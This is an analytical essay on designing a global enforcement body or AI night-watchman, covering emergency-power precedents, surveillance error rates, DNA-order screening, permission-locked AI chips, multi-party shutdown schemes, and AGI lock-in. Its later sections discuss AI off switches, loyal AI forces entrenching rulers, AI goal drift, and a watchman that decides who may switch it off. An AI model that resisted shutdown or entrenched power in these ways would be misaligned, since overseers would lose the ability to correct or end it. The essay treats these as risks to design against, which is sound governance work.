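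Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the committee had listed in October 2001, sued in the European courts. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the regulation that froze his assets, because he had had no chance to defend himself. The court could not overrule the Security Council, but without such regulations the Council's sanctions would have had little effect in Europe. In 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list, and in 2011 it decided that her advice to remove a name would take effect unless every committee member disagreed or the matter went to the Council. The committee removed Kadi in 2012, eleven years after listing him.

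The most powerful states wanted to keep both the lists and the lawmaking, so their wishes do not explain why only the lawmaking survived intact. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that an emergency power lasts if its supporters can persuade others that it is proportionate. That was easier to do for the lawmaking, which restricted only states and faced its crucial test in 2004, when fear of terrorism was still high. The lists took away individuals' basic rights, and the main dispute over them came after that fear had faded.

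Six cases can't prove a general rule, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests mixed prospects for limiting a body that polices engineered pathogens. Its arrests and raids would provoke the kind of opposition that led to limits on the lists. But the danger would never clearly end, so people might keep believing that the body's powers were necessary.

WHO's members have also both expanded and restricted its emergency powers. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, WHO warned travellers to avoid places such as Hong Kong and Toronto without authorization to do so. Its members later made many of the powers it had assumed permanent in new health regulations. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health*, see a slippery slope, since a body with emergency powers may come to treat more problems as emergencies. But after WHO declared swine flu a pandemic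 in 2009 and the disease proved milder than many had feared, critics accused WHO of overreacting, and its members placed several restrictions on it. Five years later, WHO was slow to respond to Ebola in West Africa and declared an emergency only after nearly a thousand people had died.

The International Health Regulations let WHO's director-general declare an international emergency after hearing a committee of experts. The recommendations that follow lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them, and governments do not have to follow them. WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still renewing it more than eleven years later. Repeated renewal does little harm when it only extends advice, but if WHO could send troops, the ability to renew an emergency forty times by the same procedure would be a serious worry.

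### Inspections that failed or never happened

In the polio case, an emergency power has never lapsed. Arms control bodies have more often had the opposite problem. They see a danger but can't act on it, or they have a power that nobody dares to use.

In 1992, samples taken by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993, after the United States had shown the agency's board satellite photographs, the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites that seemed to contain nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported this to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's reactor from 1994 until 2002, and the country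 tested its first bomb in 2006. The agency did not demand a special inspection in Syria, even after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a much stronger power. Any member can ask for a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote against it within twelve hours, so an accused government would need 31 votes to stop it. On paper, this is close to what a global enforcement body would want. Yet no member requested one from 1997, when the convention took effect, until 2025, even when Syria was using chemical weapons after joining. Members relied on fact-finding missions instead, and in 2018 they voted to create a team that could name those responsible.

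Governments have understandable reasons not to request an inspection. The accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and may face an inspection in return. The longer nobody uses the power, the more dramatic the first request would be. A global enforcement body meant to act once in fifty years could have the same problem, and its staff would also have little practice.

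There is no emergency power for pathogens, even an unused one. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. The convention's members spent years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Members set up a new working group in 2022, but it had not agreed on a system by autumn 2025.

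A member can complain to the Security Council, but the accused may have a veto there. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American support for laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, and the United States, Britain and France voted against.

### Lessons for the design of a global power

The Roman rule that the dictator could not appoint himself is probably the most important one to copy, and Hindenburg's use of Article 48 is the best argument for it. In a global enforcement body, the officers who carry out raids should neither decide whether there is an emergency nor control the evidence for it. The finding about second chambers is a reason to keep the procedure quick enough for officers to follow in a real crisis. The chemical convention's twelve-hour vote is one way to do this, because action goes ahead unless others stop it in time. That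 rule would be dangerous, though, for anything more forceful than an inspection.

Expiry dates matter even more in a council with vetoes. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990 without an end date, so lifting them required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. The sanctions lasted almost thirteen years. If they had expired after a year, any permanent member could have ended them by vetoing the renewal. By adding an expiry date, the founders of a global body could shift power from members who want to keep a measure to those who want to end it. Ackerman's rising majorities would also make measures harder to extend, without giving any single country a veto.

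Outside review mostly works after the fact. Kadi waited seven years to win his case, and the American Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1944, during the war. Judges are understandably reluctant to overrule a government that says thousands may die. Review can still stop an emergency measure from becoming permanent, and it can lead to compensation for people the body has wrongly detained or whose laboratories it has damaged. Publishing the evidence after a few years would also help, because officers would know that outsiders would eventually check their claims.

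A short list of grounds for an emergency needs protection too, because it tends to grow. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* finds that the average emergency constitution named about one kind of event that could justify an emergency in 1950, and about 1.7 by 2011. Vague grounds are worse than numerous ones. A judge can check whether a self-spreading pathogen has been released, but "general danger", which a quarter of emergency constitutions accept, covers almost anything.

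### A body that does not depend on states

All these international bodies needed governments to carry out their decisions. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that their emergency powers depend on the acquiescence of those who have to obey and on at least the tacit consent of the strongest members. This dependence helped Kadi, because the Council could not freeze money in Europe by itself. It also helped North Korea, because the agency could not force its way into Yongbyon.

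A treaty organization that relied on national police would keep both the protection and the weakness, and the lessons would apply to it almost unchanged. It would be no better than the International Atomic Energy Agency at dealing with a determined government. The Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed to solve this problem for nuclear weapons by removing the veto over punishments, but it never took effect.

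A body with its own forces and sensors could enter Yongbyon, but Kadi would lose his protection, because the body could ignore a European court even if it ruled in his favour. Rome and Weimar are better guides to such a body than the Security Council, because their holders of emergency powers also commanded soldiers. The founders could try to recreate the early Roman army by recruiting officers from many countries for short terms, with jobs to return to at home. This would make it harder for a commander to build a personal following, but might not be enough if the commander could offer the officers something better than their old jobs.

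An AI night-watchman would have no soldiers who could refuse an order, which would remove one of the oldest limits on rulers. It would also remove Sulla's problem of an army that expects a reward. If engineers could build the system to shut down reliably after six months unless outsiders renewed its authority, its expiry date would be firmer than any in the constitutions that Bjørnskov and Voigt studied. But if they got this wrong, there might be no one strong enough to enforce the date. The 853 emergencies can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because in every one of them the people giving orders depended on others to carry them out.

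## Whether monitoring can be narrow and its use need several consents

An emergency-only power needs some way to watch for threats between emergencies. One answer is Bostrom's standby system, which governments would build in advance but hardly use until a threat appeared. The main objection to it is Julian Sanchez's warning about compulsory home cameras, which he made in 2013 while writing for the Cato Institute against the US National Security Agency's bulk collection of communications records.

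In Cato Unbound's *Rules and Architectures* (2014), Sanchez argues that adequate rules aren't enough to justify building any surveillance system a government finds useful. He wants people to judge the system's "architecture" as well, because two systems with the same purpose can differ in important ways. Suppose one camera network records everything and officials promise not to look, while another can't record until three separate organizations unlock it. The written rules could be identical, but a dishonest official could do far more with the network that always records.

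### False alarms

Even honest officials would have to deal with mistakes. Suppose a system watches all eight billion people, including 8,000 would-be attackers, and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 each year. It would flag about eight million innocent people, or about 1,000 for each attacker if it also flagged every attacker. Bostrom thinks a frightened public might accept 100 for each attacker, which would require the system to wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

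The result also depends on how often the system screens people. If it screened everyone daily with the same error rate, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 31 per cent of innocent people at least once in a year.

A second check reduces the number of innocent suspects but may also clear some attackers. If human officers wrongly confirmed one false alarm in a thousand, about 8,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion, or one for each attacker. But if the software and the officers each missed one attacker in ten, 19 per cent of attackers would get through, which would be far too many if everyone had access to the technology.

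Bostrom mentions another second check in a note. The system could send an anonymous copy of a suspicious recording to 100 random citizens, and pass the original to the authorities if at least ten thought it worth investigating. With eight million alarms a year, that would mean 800 million viewings, or one a year for every ten people. Citizens would then make the first decision instead of the officers, though citizens can panic too.

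False alarms matter less if they do less harm to the people wrongly suspected. Bostrom notes that when the authorities are unsure about a suspect, they might only bar that person from buying the necessary equipment instead of locking them up.

### Watching a chokepoint

Watching fewer people greatly reduces the number of false alarms. The table assumes that one person in a million is a would-be attacker and that the system flags every attacker and one innocent person in a thousand.

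| People watched | Would-be attackers | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 8 million |
| 1 million | 1 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.03 | 30 |

Every row still has 1,000 innocent people for each attacker, because attackers are equally rare among the people watched in each. The benefit is that the system troubles thirty innocent people instead of eight million.

A chokepoint can also provide better evidence. An order for part of a dangerous virus is close to the act the system is meant to prevent, whereas camera footage of someone handling glassware could mean almost anything. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, tested their screening system, SecureDNA, on 67 million base pairs (DNA letters) made by suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. It would have denied 0.41 per cent of the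 genes. If all the customers were innocent, its error rate was about four times the one in the table.

Yet Baum and colleagues, who include Esvelt, estimate that such a system would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. In their test, every denied gene was closely related to a listed hazard. A laboratory that works with such pathogens should already have permission from a safety authority, and could resolve a denial by proving it has that permission. The test measured false alarms, though, and could not show how many cleverly disguised orders the system would miss.

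### Structured transparency

Bostrom's own answer to the danger of a standby system is structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could run, and each decision-maker would see only what she legitimately needed. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) divides the idea into five parts and compares each with a way of protecting a letter:

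- Input privacy keeps others from reading the information that goes in, as an envelope does.
- Output privacy keeps people from working out more from the answer than they should know. The sender of a letter achieves this by leaving sensitive details out.
- Input verification shows that the information comes from the right source, like a signature.
- Output verification shows that nobody has altered the result, like a wax seal.
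- Flow governance settles who can change the arrangement. The comparison is with a safe whose combination only the recipient knows.

Flow governance matters most for a global enforcement body. If one official could replace the list of what a system searches for, a system that searches for viruses and reveals nothing else could be used to search for banned books next year.

These tools might also help weaker countries check on stronger ones. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) argues that small actors could audit information they can't see. For example, a small country might verify that a large one had run the agreed test on all its laboratories' orders, without reading any of the orders itself.

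Software for some of this has existed for years, but it doesn't remove the need for trust. *Syft 0.5* (2021) describes an early version, and in one of its examples users still relied on the authority that had vouched for the other side's credentials. Cryptography can show that a message came from whoever holds a particular key, but someone has to confirm who that is.

### Screening DNA orders without reading them

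SecureDNA is the most developed example of narrow monitoring. DNA customers want to keep their orders secret because a sequence may be a valuable trade secret. The people who maintain the list of hazards want to keep parts of it secret too, because it could tell an attacker what to make. The system compares the two without revealing either:

1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, the shortest of them 30 letters long, and disguises each piece with a random number.
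2. It sends the disguised pieces to key servers, which scramble them with a secret key. The servers can't see the original pieces.
3. The software removes the effect of the random number. This leaves a code that depends only on the piece and the key.
4. The software sends the codes to a database, which holds codes for known hazards made with the same key. The database reports any matches.
5. The database also returns a signed and dated certificate, which states how many pieces it checked and against which version of the list.

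If the scrambling used no secret key, the database's operator could scramble every likely sequence in advance and look up each customer's codes, and a supplier could do the same to discover the hazards. The key servers also limit how many pieces anyone can scramble, so nobody can work through all the possibilities.

A single key server would be an obvious target, so the designers split the key. In their example, five servers each hold a share, and any three can do the scrambling together without assembling the whole key. DNA orders around the world can therefore continue if two servers break down. The servers also replace their shares, perhaps every two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three of them before the next change.

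If an order contains no hazards, screening reveals to the database how long the order is and perhaps whether parts of it match another customer's order. Nobody has to know the whole list of hazards. A scientist who discovers a new threat could add it without telling the people who run the servers, or even the other scientists who contribute.

The certificate proves that the database checked certain pieces, but it can't make a company obey the result. Baum and colleagues treat the answer as final for benchtop machines and as advice for large suppliers. A supplier can also ignore the system unless its machines are locked to it. Customers have to trust the scientists who write the list, since nobody can read it and outsiders can't easily look for wrong entries. For DNA this is a modest problem, because a researcher whose harmless order fails will probably complain. But a similar system for searching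 private messages could hide a list of forbidden opinions.

Suppliers can use SecureDNA for free, but its design has flaws. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found that the key servers and database can't identify who is contacting them, and that the system can't detect some changes to the database's answers. The first flaw makes it harder to limit how many queries each user can make. Engineers can probably fix these flaws, but it took outside experts to find them, and a secret system would not get that help.

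### AI inspectors that forget

SecureDNA can be so narrow because it searches for exact matches to a list of hazards. Nobody can write a similar list of everything a person might do while building a weapon at home. Software that monitors for such activity has to use judgement, which requires access to a great deal of information.

A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggested in outline letting an AI inspector see everything and then erasing its memory. The inspector would run on a sealed computer, examine the recordings, and report either "no violation" or the specific rule violated. It would then delete the recordings and everything it had worked out from them. The operators would see only the report.

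Short reports alone do not protect people if the operators can keep changing the question. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of people who match, so 33 well-chosen questions could identify one person among eight billion. The designers would therefore also have to set the questions in advance and require several parties to consent to any change.

If the evidence is erased, anyone the inspector wrongly accuses can't use the recording to show that the inspector misunderstood it. But if someone keeps the recording, the promise to forget means little. A compromise would be to keep only the recordings that led to an accusation, locked so that a court and the accused person's lawyer must both agree to open them.

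A sealed computer might prove which program it had run, but not that the program's judgement was good, that its developers had not secretly trained it to report dissidents, or that no one had copied the recordings before they reached the inspector. Some of the parts already exist. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, handles AI requests on servers designed not to keep users' data, and Apple publishes the servers' software so that researchers can check it. But the inspector is only an idea, so nobody can yet offer the strong guarantees on which Forethought's support for a night-watchman depends.

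### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen asks a more ambitious question, whether people could design a surveillance system that suppresses catastrophic risks and also guarantees liberties at least as good as today's. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provable" he means very strong guarantees. Some would be mathematical, but others would have to be practical safeguards, because no proof can cover everything that happens in the real world.

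He is hopeful because past systems were designed badly from the public's point of view. Their builders allowed little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among people with different motives and usually faced no competition. Designers who put the public first might therefore find many easy improvements, as the makers of the messaging app Signal did by putting users first.

Nielsen is also surprised that today's surveillance seems to have done so little harm, given that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen. This is weak evidence about a global enforcement body, because Apple can't arrest anyone and its customers can switch to another company. A body that replaced both safeguards with cryptography would rely on cryptography much more than Apple does.

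Nielsen leaves the design for later work, so there is no design to test yet. The idea is still useful as a standard, because it requires supporters of surveillance to state which liberties they guarantee and how an ordinary person could check those guarantees.

Even a good design could fail in practice. Bostrom warns that someone might subvert the project while building it, or that the system's faults might appear only after it has run normally for a while. A system that worked perfectly could also inspire other governments to build versions without the safeguards.

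### Computer chips that need permission

A government can also control dangerous computing without looking at what anyone computes. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin describes AI chips that stop working unless they keep receiving permission. They would be used to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He would consider this only if he became convinced that making people legally liable for AI disasters was not enough.

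Each large-scale AI machine would contain a secure chip that checked every week for a digital signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any signature were missing, the machine would stop. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but any chip can check it.

The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not stop one country's machines while keeping another's running. Buterin likes this because governments usually exempt their armed forces from safety rules. It also means nobody could withhold signatures to punish a particular company or critic. He would leave out consumer devices, and thinks the nuisance of getting a signature online every week would discourage anyone from adding them later.

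*How to not build AGI*, from the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, describes a metered version. A "governor" would license a user to do a certain amount of AI training or to run a model for a certain time. When the user used up the allowance, the chips would need new permission. If the allowances were small, the governor could turn off a model quickly by not renewing the licence.

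Aguirre's version can stop one dangerous user without stopping everyone else. That makes it more useful for enforcement but also easier to abuse, since a governor could cut off a rival. By default, the governor would be the company that sells the chips, but Aguirre notes that the chips could instead require signatures from a minimum number out of several governors. He thinks the governor could work from usage figures alone, without access to anyone's data or models, and that the monitoring software could be open to inspection.

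In either version, a chip can verify that the right keys signed a message. People would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer not to have built in a secret way around the check. They would also need treaty inspectors to confirm that no large collection of uncontrolled chips existed.

Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version. He points to phones that their owners can lock remotely and data-centre processors with functions the manufacturer can unlock. These examples show that remote control of hardware is practical, but they were not designed to withstand a government that owns thousands of chips and has years to take them apart. No chipmaker is known to sell AI chips that need signatures from international bodies, so Buterin's scheme remains a design.

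It would also take time to become effective. Suppose that every new AI chip had the lock and that the world's total computing power doubled each year. The older chips would still make up more than 10 per cent of the total for over three years, and during that time the bodies could not cut the total by 90 per cent.

The effect would not last long either. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate applied to the most advanced AI and continued during a pause, it would take two and a half years for better methods to cancel a 90 per cent cut in computing power, and about five years to cancel a 99 per cent cut. Buterin accepts that the scheme is a stopgap, and thinks a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer did five years earlier.

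### How many people should have to agree

All these proposals divide control among several parties, so designers have to decide how many must agree. Suppose, for illustration, that each party has a 10 per cent chance of going along with an abuse and a 90 per cent chance of agreeing in time in a real emergency. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

| Consents needed | Chance that an attempted abuse succeeds | Chance of timely action in an emergency |
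|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1 per cent | 73 per cent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 per cent | 59 per cent |

With five key-holders, each additional consent required makes abuse much harder but timely action less certain. Requiring all five is a poor choice because one absent or stubborn key-holder can block a response to a real attack. Requiring three or four looks better than relying on one person, both for preventing abuse and for acting in time.

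Real key-holders will not be so independent. Sanchez worries about officials who misuse a system in a panic, and a panic can affect all of them at once. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a panic so severe that every key-holder would agree to anything, the chance of abuse could not fall below 5 per cent however many keys there were. Political alliances can instead block action. If two of the five key-holders belonged to the same alliance and refused to act against a friendly country, a system that needed four consents could never act against that country.

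Splitting control therefore works best when the key-holders have different interests and separate sources of information. Five officials who all read the same intelligence report provide little more protection than one. Splitting control also works better for routine tasks than for difficult judgements. SecureDNA's servers can respond within seconds because they only apply a key, but five governments may need days to decide whether a laboratory is making a weapon.

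### Stopping unless renewed, or running unless halted

Requiring several consents can make AI easier or harder to stop, depending on what happens when nobody acts. Buterin's chips need all three signatures to keep running, so any one of the signing bodies can stop them. The "Off Switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is a broader plan to build the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI on demand. If AI runs until several governments agree to halt it, one government's refusal may keep it running.

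A system that stops by default is safer if communications fail or if someone prevents the key-holders from meeting, but it also stops by accident. If each of Buterin's three bodies had a 1 per cent chance of failing to sign in any week, because of a technical fault or a dispute, the chance of a year without a shutdown would be only about 21 per cent. Letting any two of the three keep the machines running would raise that to over 98 per cent, but then one worried body could not stop them alone. If all three signatures were required, any of the bodies could also threaten to withhold its signature until it got something it wanted.

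The same rule protects people under surveillance from those who run the system. If cameras needed fresh signatures from all three bodies every week, any one body that thought the emergency was over could end the recording by not signing. Attackers might wait for the signatures to lapse, so the rule suits a short emergency better than a permanent danger. The cameras would also stay in place after the signatures stopped, and a government with enough engineers might replace the chips that check for signatures.

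## Whether such a power could be changed or ended

Caplan argued that the worst tyrannies of the twentieth century ended mainly because their rulers died and the heirs lost faith after seeing how people lived elsewhere. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove this cause of change and most others. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given person. They think it would let a world power that nobody could challenge pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

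Such a power could begin with an agreement rather than a tyrant. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that many groups might agree to ban weapons that could bring down civilization and want the ban to last forever. A global enforcement body would exist to enforce such a ban.

### What has ended governments so far

| Cause | Example | How AI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign defeat | The Spanish and their local allies overthrew the Aztec empire after about a century | A single world power would have no foreign enemies |
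| Death of rulers | New leaders changed course after Stalin and Mao | AI systems do not age, and new medicine might keep human rulers alive |
| Disloyal supporters | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and officials |
| Popular revolt | Crowds overwhelm a government that its army still supports | AI systems watch everyone and command far greater force |
| Changing values | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | The government preserves its original goals and blocks inventions that threaten them |

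The death of rulers may matter less than Caplan thinks. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators apparently lose power in other ways, so a drug that stopped ageing would not by itself make a regime permanent.

Losing the support of soldiers and officials is a more serious danger for a dictator. MacAskill points out that a dictator with an automated army and bureaucracy would no longer depend on that support. The regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Strikes would not work either, because AI systems could also run the farms and power stations.

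Watching everyone would be expensive at first. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, giving each of eight billion people a full-time AI watcher would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. They report that the price of computing has fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. The annual cost would fall to about $2.3 trillion after ten years at the fastest rate, or after more than thirty at the slowest.

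### How the same goals could last

Written rules become harder to apply as the world changes, because nobody can ask the people who wrote them about new cases. The Bible's writers, for example, left no answers to the moral questions that later inventions raised. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could store its goals in an AI mind that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders. When a new problem arose, the institution would start several fresh copies of that mind, describe the problem to each in a different way, and let them debate it. Keeping copies in many places and using error-correcting software would protect the stored mind from decay and local disasters.

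The AI systems that do the daily work would have to keep learning, and learning might change their goals. The institution could reset them often and have less experienced systems check their decisions. If an argument reliably turned the AI systems against their original goals, the institution could stop them from encountering it. At the extreme, the institution could halt all progress in philosophy and technology. Halting progress would preserve a mistaken rule as effectively as a good one, because people often discover their mistakes through new arguments and inventions.

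Finnveden and colleagues think an institution might only need to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving for space without permission in order to stay dominant. The night-watchman in the 2025 proposal already has duties in all three areas. Keeping its remit narrow would leave people freer in most of their lives, but would not make it easier to remove.

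### What the argument assumes

In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* (2021), Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point in his own case that this could be the most important century in history. He called his earlier discussion of it "hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. He could point only to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. That paper is much more thorough, but it still relies on several assumptions that nobody can test yet.

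One assumption is that engineers can make AI systems reliably pursue a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would find this easier than today's AI companies do. It could use systems no smarter than people, and it could work slowly because it could ban careless competitors. If the problem still proved too hard, they think people who kept building more capable AI would probably lose control to it, so ordinary human politics would not continue in that case either.

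They are less sure that the goals would stay the same. People's values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that change with experience, and an AI's values might too. A majority vote among many slightly different systems would cancel out random changes, but it would not help if the same experience changed most of them in the same way.

The institution would also need overwhelming military and economic power from the start. On this point, Finnveden and colleagues worry most about hacking, because a world that depends on one central system might be vulnerable to a single attack that would do less damage if power were divided.

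If all this were possible, the arrangement could become permanent without anyone ever choosing permanence. The people in charge might not want to bind themselves forever, but only to have a few decades of safety from war and rapid change. They might then extend the arrangement because they had already made most of the sacrifices it required.

Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. That is very speculative, but a global enforcement body could do great harm in far less time. If it lasted two centuries after most people wanted to end it, several generations would live and die under it. Loyal AI forces might be enough to keep it in power that long, even if their goals slowly drifted.

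### The amendment dilemma

Founders who fear this could still include a procedure for changing the power. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could resist all changes except the kinds its founders endorsed, such as those made by democratic vote. The founders would then have to decide how difficult to make the procedure.

Forethought warns that a code could prevent moral and social progress if it is too broad and too hard to change, and that people could alter it for their own purposes if it is too easy to change. For example, if a body banned all work on a family of viruses and scientists later needed that work to make a vaccine, a strict procedure for changing the code might let one government keep the ban in place while people died. With a looser procedure, a group with a bare majority could add "endangering public order" to the list of forbidden acts and use the body against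 its own critics.

One compromise would make the list hard to lengthen but easy to shorten. This would suit people who mainly fear tyranny. It would be less reassuring to those who fear engineered plagues, because a majority could remove plagues from the list, either carelessly or because some governments wanted such weapons for themselves.

### A consensus of unnamed powers

The strict procedure in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* is a consensus of the major powers. It would not name the United States or China as those powers, because they might no longer be important in 10 or 100 years. The proposal compares naming them to an important treaty, still in force today, that gives the Vatican significant power.

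The United Nations is similarly hard to change. Its Charter of 1945 names five permanent members of the Security Council, and amending it requires the consent of all five, so each can block any amendment that would take away its veto. India has no permanent seat, though it has more people than any of the five.

If the rule doesn't name the major powers, someone has to decide which countries count. Population, wealth, computing power and military strength would each produce a different list. Military strength is the most obvious measure today, but it would mean little once the watchman could defeat any army. If wealth were the test, a country might split in two to gain a second vote. If the watchman interpreted the rule itself, it would decide who could switch it off.

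The number of powers that must all agree to an amendment also matters. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of supporting a sensible amendment, it would pass 81 per cent of the time with two powers but only 35 per cent with ten. Adding more countries makes the rule fairer but also makes errors harder to correct.

Governments could agree on a change that their citizens oppose. MacAskill warns that automated armies could help leaders seize permanent power in their own countries. If several leaders did this, they could jointly amend the watchman's duties so that it protected them from revolt. The strict amendment procedure would then stop later generations from undoing the change.

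The other difficulty is that countries could not threaten force when negotiating an end to the watchman's rule. A reader of the 2025 proposal observed that such negotiations would depend on what happens if they fail. If the watchman stays, the countries that benefit most from its rules have the strongest position, because they can refuse to change anything or demand large concessions for agreeing. The others could still restrict trade, but the watchman is supposed to prevent underhanded bargaining, so it might have to decide whether to allow such pressure in talks about ending its own rule.

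If the watchman instead shut down whenever the talks failed, the advantage would shift to countries that wanted it gone, which could demand concessions for letting it continue. A well-armed country that expected to win the next war would gain most from this rule. The founders therefore could not make the default neutral by leaving the matter open.

Some people would be happy for the watchman to be permanent. One reader recommended Tim Underwood's novel *The Accord*, in which something like it rules the universe forever, and tentatively favoured that system as a basis for future government. The proposal's author sees the watchman as a transition, but he leaves later arrangements to later generations, so he cannot say what would do its work if they ended it.

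### Waiting before fixing the rules

Forethought would postpone any final version of its code until people have reflected carefully. It would consider keeping probes in the solar system until technology is close to its limits, because people would then know which dangers the watchmen had to prevent.

A body on Earth could not wait that long, because it would have to act against dangers that arrive much earlier. But governments could delay those dangers. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* argues that people can delay superintelligence long enough to prepare for it, but cannot prevent it.

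Waiting could also rule out some fair agreements. MacAskill argues that these are possible only while nobody knows who will win. A country with a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything may prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share, but once it has won, it has no reason to share. The founders might therefore have to agree early on who can amend the rules, even if they leave the rules themselves until later.

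### Several designs

Using several designs, as Forethought suggests, would avoid a bug shared by every watchman but give each new design its own chance to fail.

The balance depends on how the designs work together. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw.

| Arrangement | What would cause a disaster | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One design guards the whole world | That design has a flaw | 1 per cent |
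| Each of three designs guards a different region | Any one has a flaw | About 3 per cent |
| Three designs guard every region and decide by majority | Any two have flaws | About 0.03 per cent |

Dividing the world into regions is the worst arrangement for stopping pathogens. Majority decisions look far safer, but only if the two sound systems could together overpower a faulty one that refused to accept the vote. The three systems may also share flaws, because the same engineers could misunderstand the treaty and build the same mistake into every design.

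### When to end the restrictions

Forethought also suggests that the watchmen could switch themselves off after people had settled every star system they could reach, ideally once the expansion of space had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Finnveden and colleagues mention a prediction that this isolation will begin in about 150 billion years. Most people might live after the shutdown, in which case only a small fraction would live under surveillance. However, nobody would then prevent a distant civilization from creating suffering. Countries on Earth will always be within reach of one another, so a watchman on Earth would need another reason to switch off.

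Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers what such a reason might be. He imagines that NATO's members and China agree to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, and asks when they should raise the limit. He looks for precedents in treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None sets out specific conditions that would end the treaty entirely. Their exit clauses are mainly for countries that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

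Finke rates seven approaches by how accurately they track the danger, how easily countries could verify that the condition had been met, how much sovereignty they preserve, and how well they have worked before.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
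| A country leaves because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Countries set the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are his own judgements, and he gives accuracy the most weight. Preparedness does best on accuracy because it depends on whether people can now handle the danger, through safer AI and a society better able to withstand its effects. However, experts may disagree about how much progress is enough. A fixed date is easy to verify but isn't tied to the level of danger, and companies could spend the waiting period getting ready to race ahead.

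Finke recommends an agreement that would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If countries could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has so far built a frontier data centre. That would give members some time to respond if an outsider suddenly began to catch up.

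Not all of this would suit a global enforcement body, because a right to withdraw would create the gap the body is meant to close. Finke himself would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

A period without incidents would be hard to interpret as well. If nobody released an engineered virus for twenty years, the body might be working or might never have been needed. Finke also warns that someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could cause incidents on purpose.

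Preparedness seems the most promising condition for pathogens because governments could test it. For example, they might release a harmless tracer without warning and see how quickly the monitoring system found it. If countries repeatedly passed tests of detection, protective equipment and vaccine production, they could reduce the body's powers step by step. Someone other than the body should run the tests, because its staff would lose their jobs if everyone passed.

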